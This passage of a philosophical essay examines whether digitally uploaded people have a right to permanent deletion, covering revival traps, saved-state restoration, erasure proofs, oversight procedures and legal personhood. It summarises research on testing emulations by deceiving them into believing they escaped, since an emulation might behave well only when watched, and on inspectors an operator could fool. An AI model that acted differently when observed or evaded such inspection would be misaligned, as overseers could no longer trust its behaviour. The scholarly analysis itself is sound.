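The argument also depends on the assumption that a restored person who chooses to stop will not be started again. If the operator may restart the same saved state the next morning, her choice to stop is not final. She would wake with no memory of having left, and he could keep restarting her and asking until one copy agreed to stay.

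### Revived into a trap

Thau thinks the most serious challenge to her proposal is the danger that revivers would make people suffer. Story argues from the same danger that cryonics can leave people worse off, because somebody might revive them into a trap situation, which he defines as one in which a person's life has permanently ceased to be worth living and she is unable to end it. He is responding to the many defenders of cryonics who call it a bet that cannot leave anyone worse off, since the alternative is certain death.

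Story's earlier popular essay *Cryonics* (2022) describes four ways a revived person could be trapped. Preservation might damage a woman's brain so badly that she wakes with severe dementia, and doctors might then keep her alive for centuries. She might find an unfamiliar society unbearable, but the law might forbid her to die. Researchers might study her cruelly as a rare specimen of the twenty-first century. Or a technology company might upload her to a virtual world and refuse to let her leave because her activity earned it money. In the 2024 version of the last case, the simulation runs at 10,000 times normal speed, so 50 years outside become 500,000 years of unbearable tedium inside.

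Story gives no probabilities, but on his numbers even a very unlikely trap could matter. If a restoration that went well would give a person 40 good years, and a year in the trap is as bad as an ordinary year is good, then a chance of about one in 12,500 of a 500,000-year trap would cancel the expected benefit.

This calculation does not prove that restoration is a bad bet, because an optimist can produce an equally huge number by imagining 500,000 happy years on a fast computer. It does show how valuable an exit is, since someone who can leave cuts the bad outcome from 500,000 years to however long leaving takes and keeps her chance of the good one. The argument from reversibility holds only if her exit is assured.

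Story argues that nobody can know whether, as defenders might say, a society advanced enough to revive people would be too decent to trap them. Story adds that the sympathetic organisations now looking after preserved bodies may not be in charge when revival becomes possible. A society could also trap someone without being cruel. A virtual world might have a rule against suicide that is sound for almost all its residents but traps a rare newcomer from another century.

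An assured exit would free a person from the company, the researchers and the law, but it would not help the woman with dementia, who could not ask to use it. She would need to have said in advance how much damage was too much. The Cryonics Society describes an implied promise by cryonics organisations not to revive people until they can restore them exactly as they were, but concedes that the promise is soon qualified.

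### A right to leave permanently

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) tentatively suggest that, because digital people are easy to restore from saved copies, we might consider a right to leave certain conditions permanently, and therefore a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. They do not want digital people to have as many rights as possible, since some rights could make it easier for AI systems to take power.

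Leaving certain conditions for good is different from ceasing to exist. An upload might leave an abusive employer for another server and live there happily. Her right would then prohibit the employer from running her old saved states, but it need not stop her new operator from restoring her after a crash. Ines no longer wants to exist anywhere, so a ban on restoring her would protect her only if it applied to every operator. MacAskill and Moorhouse separately mention the option to be turned off as a possible right.

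A copy may not remember refusing, just as a person may not after a rollback. If an upload objected on Tuesday, her employer could delete her and start the state he saved on Monday, which would have no memory of the objection. The ban would therefore have to cover that state too, and operators should have to check an independent register of refusals before starting anyone.

A right to leave gives a person little protection if the operator controls whether they want to leave. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect developers to feel commercial pressure to train AI systems to prefer servitude or to deny having morally relevant feelings. They suggest a minimum design standard that sentient digital minds must be able to express their interests freely and accurately. An operator who edited Ines so that she could no longer ask to leave would violate that standard even if he left her legal right intact.

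In the forum post *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening*, the writer would agree to be preserved only with a guaranteed right to die after revival. Losing that right would be far worse after revival than during an ordinary life, because an ordinary lifespan limits how long anyone can suffer, while a society able to revive people might keep them alive indefinitely.

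Cryonics companies reply that only a good world would bother to revive anyone. This does not reassure the writer, whose life was painful even though nothing that happened in it counted as abuse, and who notes that the law returns runaway children to their homes. People can believe their society is kind while it keeps others where they are miserable. Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, accepts members' statements of their revival preferences but cannot guarantee that anyone will follow them.

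The writer's reasoning also supports a less comfortable conclusion, that a restored person should have to wait before she leaves. If she could live for thousands of years, she would lose much more by leaving during a bad year, and there would be more time for a cure to appear. This is a good reason to delay her but not to keep her indefinitely, and the longer she might live, the more important it is that the wait has a fixed end. A wait of 90 days is trivial compared with either 500,000 years of misery or a thousand years of happiness.

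### When the refusal came from an illness

Suppose the operator deletes Ines at her request, and an inquiry later finds that depression had left her unable to make the decision. Her request for permanent deletion was also a refusal to be restored, and her incapacity invalidates both. A ban on restoring people who have refused should therefore not apply to her.

But an invalid refusal is not consent. If any saved state survived, a guardian would have to work out from her letters and past statements what she would have wanted. The guardian would also have to choose between the states. The one saved two months into her depression would wake ill, so nobody should start it before there was a treatment. The earlier one would wake healthy but might soon develop the same depression, so somebody should be ready to help her.

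The guardian should restore her at most once, and only if she is guaranteed a way out. If she refuses again when she is well and fully informed, the ban on restoring her should cover all her saved states. Secretly keeping a copy after every deletion, in case the request was a symptom of illness, would make permanent deletion impossible for everybody, so an operator has to settle doubts about a person's capacity before deleting them.

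An upload might also end her own life during an illness, without any assessment, while her saved states remained. Her act would show that she wanted her suffering to stop, but not that she had considered living without it and refused. Since many suicide attempts among living people are impulsive, nobody should treat suicide in itself as a do-not-restore directive. A separate directive that she wrote while she had capacity should count however she died.

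None of this applies to living people. Nobody has ever restored a person who died, so the idea of restoration is no reason to risk death or delay treatment or rescue.

The forum essay *You Only Live Twice* treats a failure to sign up for cryonics as a sign that someone has lost hope or the will to live. It also says that medieval peasants deserved more dignity than they would have thought to ask for. The same is true of some depressed people, who ask for nothing because they expect nothing. But if every refusal were evidence of despair, no directive refusing restoration could be valid, even one from somebody who had enjoyed her life and thought it long enough.

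Story argues that waking in the distant future would probably be a transformative experience, one that changes both what a person knows and what she cares about, as having a first child can. She therefore cannot confidently judge beforehand how good it would be for her. Story directs this argument at people who assume they would enjoy the future, but it also applies to someone who refuses restoration because she expects to hate it. Ines would have less to guess about if she were restored in ten years rather than five hundred. But people may decline parenthood without having tried it, so the fact that she is guessing is not a reason to override her refusal.

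### A saved state that never refused

Now suppose Ines was competent. Ten years after deleting her, the operator finds that he had overlooked the healthy state. It records a woman who wanted to live and had never considered deletion. He has to decide whether Ines's refusal applies to that state.

Ines's refusal should hold while the file is inactive. She was the only instance when she refused, so she had the authority to have the file destroyed, and forbidding its use is a smaller step. The main theories of identity support the same conclusion here, though they usually differ. On the branching view, she was deciding about the rest of her own life. On the separate-persons view, starting the file would create a new person from her scan and memories, and she may refuse to let anyone use them for that. Her refusal deprives nobody of a life, because the new person does not exist yet.

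The healthy Ines recorded in the file lived through the following eight months and became the person who refused restoration. Someone who wants to start the file might call this a technicality, because the woman it records had plans and friends, and Ines refused during an illness that woman had never experienced. But competent people regularly close off things that their earlier selves wanted.

Ines's directive prohibited starting the file, but once somebody has started it, the directive gives nobody permission to delete the woman who wakes. She wants to live and has not refused anything. The law should punish whoever started her and transfer her to another operator, because otherwise anyone willing to break the ban could keep what they gained by it. She should also learn what Ines decided and why, since she may be about to develop the same depression.

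Ines could prevent some of these disputes by stating in her directive whether it covers states from before her illness, whether the discovery of an effective treatment would change her mind, and who may interpret it. If she had written only that nobody should start her while she was depressed, the directive would not cover the healthy state, and the operator would have to look for other evidence of her wishes.

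### Likenesses of the dead

Many people would leave no directive at all. *Reviving the Dead in the Digital World* (Neuroscience News, 2024) reports a survey experiment on a related question by the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki. He asked American adults to imagine that a woman in her twenties had died in a car accident and that a company was offering to bring back a digital version of her. He randomly assigned each participant to read either that she had consented to this or that she had not, then asked them to rate on a five-point scale how socially acceptable it would be to go ahead.

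Consent raised the ratings by two points compared with dissent, half the range of the scale. Fifty-eight per cent of participants found the plan acceptable when the woman had consented, compared with 3 per cent when she had dissented. Fifty-nine per cent opposed their own digital resurrection. Iwasaki concludes that the law should prohibit digital resurrection unless the person had opted in before death.

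The experiment is good evidence that people care about the wishes of the dead. It also suggests that consent is not enough for everyone, since about 40 per cent of participants objected even when the woman had agreed. But existing services of this kind train a chatbot on someone's messages and recordings, which produces a likeness rather than a conscious person.

This changes how much harm each error can do. If a company makes a likeness of a woman who had refused one, it disregards her wishes and may distress her family, but it creates nobody who could be trapped. If it fails to make one that she would have wanted, she loses little. But a person restored against her will can suffer, and a person who is never restored may lose decades of life. The 59 per cent who opposed a likeness of themselves might also answer differently if they were offered the chance to wake up.

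An opt-in rule is sensible for likenesses because wrongly prohibiting one does little harm. For saved states, the rule should prohibit starting someone who left no instructions, but it should not require anyone to destroy her. The holder would keep her in storage while looking for evidence of what she wanted.

### Preservation by default

The cryobiologist Brian Wowk (2022), in *Matters of Life and Death*, defends preservation as the cautious default in cryonics, on the principle that no patient should be left behind. Bostrom and Shulman similarly recommend that AI developers permanently store enough information to reconstruct the most advanced current systems, so that people could later revive them and improve their existence. Ideally, developers would save the full state of every instance when it ended. Bostrom and Shulman think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the cost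 of running a system on this.

Storage would also let developers restrict a potentially dangerous system now and compensate it later. When nobody can tell whether a system has wishes, storing it instead of deleting it leaves the question open.

Bostrom and Shulman mention no exception for a mind that refuses to be kept. If an operator applied their advice to a competent person who had asked for permanent deletion, she would be stored for her own benefit but against her will, in an archive that anyone might later acquire. They recommend storage because it keeps future revival possible, but this reason has little force when the person has chosen to rule revival out. A right to permanent deletion therefore has to override the default of storage. The override would be harder to apply to an AI system whose developers had trained it to welcome deletion, because its request would be better evidence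 of its training than of its interests. Storage would be safer in that case until someone could determine whether deletion was in the system's interests.

Where full states are too expensive to save, Bostrom and Shulman propose that developers keep what a computer would need to recreate them exactly, including the original model, the random numbers used in running it and a record of every input. The same method could work on an upload. Suppose the operator destroyed both of Ines's saved states but kept her scan, the random numbers and a complete log of everything she had seen and heard. He could run her life again from the beginning to the moment she asked to be deleted, and the woman he was running would go through the whole depression. A request for permanent deletion therefore has to cover the scan and the logs as well.

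## Who carries out the request and who checks it

Ines could write a request that covers her running instance, her saved states, the scan and the logs, and the operator could still ignore it. She cannot contact anyone unless he connects her, and he alone can reach the hardware she runs on.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so a person becomes less vulnerable if more people can supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if rules limit the supplier's discretion. Ines is close to the extreme, because one man controls her electricity, her company, her treatment and her only way out. She can't reduce her need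 for hardware, so protecting her means finding other people who can supply what she needs or limiting what the operator may do.

### Four ways to defeat a request

The easiest way for the operator to block Ines's request is to ignore it. Instead of refusing, he can say he is waiting for a specialist, and nobody outside will know that she asked.

He could also forge a request, if he wanted the hardware back and Ines wanted to live. Neither a digital signature nor a recording of her voice would prove much. Her signing key would be stored on his computer, and he could start copies of her until one of them said the right words. He could use the same methods to forge a withdrawal after she had made a real request.

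A subtler operator would edit out Ines's wish to die. In an example from Bradley and Saad, the fictional company OpenMind runs an emulation named Emma. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief and gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. If the operator treated Ines this way, she would sincerely tell a visitor that she had no wish to die, and only an earlier record kept by someone else could expose him.

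Finally, he could delete Ines in front of witnesses after hiding a copy. The short story "Lena", by the writer qntm, shows how a person can lose control of his copies. It is written as an encyclopedia article about a scan of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, which researchers make in 2031. At first Acevedo, or an organisation he founds, approves every duplicate, and about 80 exist by 2049. It then emerges that people have been sharing the scan and experimenting on it without asking him, and American courts decide that he has no right to control its use. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of "Lena" from an AI Perspective*, summarises the scan's history as a rise in popularity, then overuse, then obsolescence after the twenty-second century, long after Acevedo's own death in 2073.

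Even without the theft, Acevedo would have had trouble getting himself deleted. If he had asked all 80 holders to destroy their copies, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of complying, the chance that every copy would be destroyed was only about 45 per cent. As far as Ines knows, there are far fewer copies of her.

The story's title refers to a real case. For decades, engineers tested image-processing software on a photograph of a model, Lena Forsén. She said in a 2019 documentary that it was time she retired from tech, and from April 2024 the engineering body IEEE stopped allowing the picture in its publications. Nobody can retrieve the copies already on other people's computers. Those copies cannot suffer, but somebody could start a forgotten copy of Ines, who would have experiences.

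### Bradley and Saad on destruction and deception

While testing Emma, OpenMind routinely deletes whole copies of her. Bradley and Saad think this plausibly destroys many distinct persons, and that destroying a person seriously wrongs her unless there is a special justification, such as self-defence when nothing else would work.

OpenMind might claim self-defence, since an emulation with the wrong goals could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that many of the deleted copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and that the competent ones posed no immediate threat. They compare deleting them to assassinating innocent scientists because their skills might one day cause a catastrophe. OpenMind also created the danger knowingly, so it can hardly use it to justify the deletions.

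They think OpenMind's most promising defence is that its other mistreatment of Emma makes continued existence worse for her than destruction. But a company that relied on this would have to admit to the mistreatment. An operator who had made Ines miserable by isolating her would be in the same position.

Saving backups would not solve the problem either. Bradley and Saad argue that this would at best reduce the risk of wrongful destruction by wrongfully creating more people, and they ask what would stop somebody from eventually destroying the backups. Ines wants nobody to start her again, so every backup of her would also have to be destroyed.

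Emma's case shows how hard it could be to tell whether a request for deletion was valid. It does not show that honouring a valid request would wrong anyone, since she never asked for deletion. OpenMind often tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped into the real world, watches what she does and then erases her memory. It does this because an emulation who knew she was being tested could behave well until her release. Bradley and Saad accept that such deception helps with safety, but argue that lying to someone on this scale, mainly for other people's benefit, wrongs her.

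The same technique would work on Ines. The operator could put her in a simulated office with a sympathetic simulated lawyer, let her explain everything, and then roll her back to that morning. Any operator able to run Ines in a virtual environment would already have most of the equipment needed to deceive her, though Bradley and Saad do not predict that a typical emulation will suffer everything Emma does.

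### From request to deletion

A procedure designed with these dangers in mind might have six steps: private contact with an outside advocate, an independent assessment, a pause, a decision, the erasure, and verification.

The advocate receives Ines's request, dates it and keeps a record that the operator cannot alter, which makes it harder for the operator to ignore her or invent a request in her name. Ines and the advocate should speak on a fixed schedule. The LoadBear contract also requires outside contacts, but if contact depended on Ines asking for it, an operator who had edited away her wish for it could truthfully say that she had not asked. The advocate should treat a missed conversation as a sign that something may be wrong.

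Ines also has to know that the advocate is real. A password memorised before her scan would not help, because the operator could start a copy of her, connect it to a fake advocate and listen for the password. It would be safer to pause Ines, move her to a computer the advocate controls and start her there. Bostrom and Shulman hold that moving a digital mind between computers can preserve what the mind cares about in surviving, and need not be morally objectionable if the mind consents. The operator could still edit Ines before the move, or send an edited copy and keep the original, so the advocate should know her well from earlier conversations, preferably beginning before she was scanned.

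The independent assessor then gives Ines the capacity test and examines the log of changes to her model. These checks guard against a request caused by illness, outside pressure or edits to her model. They work badly if the operator chooses or pays the assessor. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies of a mind could reveal its psychological weaknesses and perfect ways of exploiting them. The operator might try fifty ways of upsetting copies of Ines until he found one that reliably made them fail the interview. To make this harder, the assessor should choose the dates and questions himself and see her more than once on the advocate's computer.

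Ines has to be running during the waiting period for it to test whether her wish lasts, so she should be paused only afterwards, while other people check the assessment. Nobody can frighten or flatter her while she is paused. To detect tampering, the advocate's computer calculates a digest of her state before and after the pause. The digest is a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if even one stored number had changed. Matching digests would not show whether anyone had copied her state. The larger risk is that nobody starts her again, so the pause should end on a date set in advance, even if the checkers have not finished.

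The operator should not make the decision, because he might save money by deleting Ines or lose the income from her work. A small panel with no financial connection to him could decide and give written reasons. Dutch euthanasia review committees examine a case after the patient has died, but a panel for uploads should examine it before deletion, when it can still correct a mistake. The panel might come to approve everything, or it might let requests pile up. If it refuses Ines, it should set a date to review her case again, because putting her off indefinitely would amount to ignoring her.

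The panel may find the request valid and still have nobody to carry it out, because the operator may sincerely believe that deleting Ines would be killing her. A surgeon who declines to operate does not stop the patient from leaving the hospital. Similarly, an operator who refuses should have to transfer Ines, along with the scan, the logs and the saved states, to somebody willing to act on the panel's decision. Otherwise he could block that decision simply because he owns the computer.

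The operator should destroy the archive (the scan, the logs and the saved states) while Ines is still running. If he deleted her first, the person with the most reason to object to a hidden file would already be gone. Once the archive has been checked, the advocate can tell her what the checks found and ask her one last time, and the operator deletes the running instance only if she says yes. The checks could take weeks, and she would have no backup during them, so a power failure could end her before she answered. She would need to accept that risk beforehand. The method also depends on the advocate knowing whether the archive is really gone.

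### What a proof of erasure shows

Cryptographers can check that a device has overwritten its memory by using a proof of secure erasure. An inspector sends the device enough random data to fill the memory completely. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device can store it all only by overwriting whatever was there before. The inspector then sends a secret number and asks for a digest calculated from that number and all the random data. Because the number arrives last, the device cannot calculate the digest as the data comes in and then discard the data. A correct digest therefore shows that the memory was full of random data and no longer contained Ines.

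The inspector must know the memory's true size, because otherwise the operator could keep her in a part he had not declared. The device must also have no connection to other computers during the test, or it could store the random data elsewhere and retrieve it when the inspector requests it. An emulated human might need one to three petabytes of memory. Filling that much over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take between nine and 28 days, so the inspector would have to watch the device for weeks.

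Even a perfect test covers only the devices the inspector examines. If the operator copied Ines to a disk in his garage the night before, every machine in the data centre would still pass. No better test can fix this, because copying a file can leave the original unchanged and an inspector cannot test a disk they do not know about.

Encryption can protect more if the operator adopts it from the beginning. Suppose he stores Ines only in encrypted form, and three trustees each hold one part of the key. When they destroy their parts, every encrypted copy becomes useless, including any stolen ones. But a computer ordinarily has to decrypt her to run her, and the operator could copy her then. Chomanski quotes two remedies that Sandberg has suggested, encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware. The first would run her without exposing her state to the operator, and the second would make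 it difficult for him to access her while she was running. Neither would retrieve a copy he had made before installing it.

An honest report to Ines would therefore list the devices that passed the test and everyone who has been able to copy her since the scan, and include a warning that an unknown copy might exist. She should hear this before she gives her final answer. If she wants deletion mainly so that nobody can ever start her again, the possibility of another copy might change her mind.

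### Who should do the checking

Every step depends on advocates, assessors and inspectors who may themselves be lazy or corrupt. Chomanski illustrates this with a story in which a genie offers a man named Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a person. She would have a good chance of a decent life, but Balthasar alone would control an implant that can alter her personality or kill her. He may accept if everybody in his world always acts justly, but should refuse if it is a world of sadists. In the real world, Chomanski argues, the answer depends on whether institutions give people selfish reasons to protect her. He adds that officials are no more virtuous than the people they supervise.

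This makes him doubt that a single protector would work. Interest groups could capture a body that licensed the creation of emulations. Several studies of child protection found that compulsory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's well-being. There is also little good evidence that the boards that review research on human subjects protect anyone. But this is partly because nobody has agreed how to measure whether the boards work, so they might be useful even though nobody has proved it.

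Chomanski proposes competing protection agencies instead. Uploads who earned money would pay an agency to protect them and could switch to a rival if it did the job badly. They might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes. He notes that if an upload is the same person as the original, that person could sign with an agency before the scan. This would suit Ines, who could choose her advocate while she was well and able to meet the candidates in person.

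An agency might still serve her badly when she asked to die. If it charged by the month, it would lose a customer when she was deleted. If she paid once in advance, it would have a reason to hurry her. Fees should therefore not depend on how long she runs. Competition also does little to help someone who is too ill to earn or to compare agencies, or whose operator won't let her call a rival.

For animal emulations, which cannot sign contracts, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He concedes that this would give potential plaintiffs an interest in finding abuse rather than preventing it. The idea could extend to human uploads who lack capacity and to hidden copies, since neither can hire anyone.

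Chomanski considers the objection that somebody might run emulations in secret. He answers that secrecy would be a problem for any system, that large projects need staff who might talk, and that agencies could look for suspicious electricity use. This is a fair answer for a laboratory running a thousand people, but a stored copy of Ines needs no staff and almost no electricity. An agency might notice only when somebody started her, and perhaps not even then if she ran slowly.

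Bostrom and Shulman go further and argue that society must be able to monitor privately owned computers, since somebody could imprison, copy or murder a digital mind without outsiders noticing. They want something like child protection services for digital minds. Digital inspectors would have full access to the hardware and would forget each search after reporting on it. Anyone could read the inspectors' source code. Such an inspector could look for hidden copies of Ines without exposing the operator's private files.

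However, an operator who ran the inspector on his own computer could deceive it as easily as OpenMind deceives Emma. The inspector would need to run on hardware the operator did not control, and it would need a way to deal with encrypted files. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. An authority with access to every computer would be dangerous too, because a corrupt official could steal the people it was meant to protect. Open code and several independent inspectorates would reduce that danger. But somebody has to look for secret copies, and competing advocates could not do that without a legal power to search.

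MacAskill and Moorhouse's design standard deals with an earlier stage and requires that digital minds be able to say they want to leave. A faithful scan of Ines would already have that ability, so for her the standard would ban removing it. It is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses the editing of a person's wishes. But it would not make anyone listen to her, and an inspector would have to read the log of edits to check whether the operator had complied.

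These proposals are compatible, and each is weak without the others. The most urgent is an advocate whom the upload chooses before the scan and the operator cannot dismiss. A search for hidden copies cannot help Ines if nobody knows she asked for deletion.

A company could also appoint a protector from its own staff. Bradley and Saad say Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, was to their knowledge the first major AI developer to hire an AI welfare officer. But they think representation inside a company falls far short of what an emulation is owed, since the company cannot ensure she is represented in the legal and political systems that also affect her. They also note that OpenMind has an incentive to prevent Emma from appearing to suffer, whether or not she does. An officer paid by the operator would face similar pressure to find that Ines was content.

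Anthropic has adopted two practices that may resemble a right to leave, but neither amounts to a right to die. In August 2025 it announced that two Claude models could end a conversation in rare cases of persistent abuse by a user. A model that ends one conversation keeps running in others, and the user can start a new one immediately. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, the stored numbers that define each one, for at least as long as the company exists. Preserving the weights is close to the opposite of permanent deletion. Anthropic also committed to interviewing models about their preferences before retiring them, but not to acting on those preferences.

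### What legal personhood would add

An upload's legal status would determine whether she could enforce any of these protections herself. *The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka, 2013) considers three possibilities.

If the law treated an uploaded person as property, her owner could tell her, in Muzyka's words, "we can rewind you, we can erase you". A variant of this approach would protect her from desecration, as the law protects human remains. Muzyka imagines a family that cannot let go of a dead relative, so they keep him in something like an urn and switch him on for birthdays. The family would drive him insane even though they treated his remains with respect.

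The law might instead give an upload some rights without making her a person. It would prohibit harmful alterations and allow disposal only after she had "expired" and only by specified methods, much as it regulates livestock. An operator could no longer delete Ines on a whim, but her own request would have no legal force, because the protections would not depend on what she wanted.

Muzyka's remaining option is to grant the upload full human personhood. If the law also regarded the upload as the same person as the original, she would keep the original's property and debts, so nobody would inherit them. If the original were still alive but in a coma, ending that life might count as suicide, as euthanasia, or as discarding a faulty organ after a transplant. If the original is awake and well, Muzyka suggests pausing the upload until the original dies, treating her as an adolescent under the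 original's supervision for three to five years, or treating her as an adult descendant immediately.

Supervision by the original would be a poor arrangement for a request to die, because the original would have to countersign most of the upload's decisions and so could veto a request from someone with an adult mind and her own suffering. Muzyka points out another flaw, that a child uploaded at five would legally be an adult five years later, when the original was ten. Treating the upload as a separate adult avoids both problems and fits the view that each instance must consent for herself.

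Legal adulthood would let Ines hire an advocate, sue the operator and hold money for her own care. She might also own the hardware she ran on. According to Chomanski, Sandberg recommends this because the hardware is in a sense her body. Anyone who deleted her without her consent could face a homicide charge.

But personhood would also make her request harder to grant. An operator who owned Ines as property could delete her whenever she asked, whereas one who deleted a legal person at her request might be guilty of killing on request or assisting a suicide. Most legal systems do not let living people demand help to die, even though they are legal persons. Legislators who recognised uploads as persons would therefore have to say when an operator may carry out a valid request, as Dutch law does for doctors, and protect operators who follow the procedure from prosecution. They would also have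 to make it a crime to keep a copy afterwards, because the person with the best claim to sue over it would no longer be running.

No court has decided the legal status of an upload, because no one has ever been uploaded. The nearest rulings concern ordinary software. A federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author. The court noted that the statute assumes authors have attributes such as a lifespan, heirs and a nationality, which machines lack. Ines had a nationality and may have heirs, so her lawyer could argue that this reasoning does not apply to her. A 2024 Utah law is a more direct obstacle because it forbids public bodies in the state to recognise artificial intelligence as a legal person. Its drafters presumably did not have in mind someone like Ines, who lived in a human body for 58 years, but a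 judge might still have to decide whether the ban covered her.
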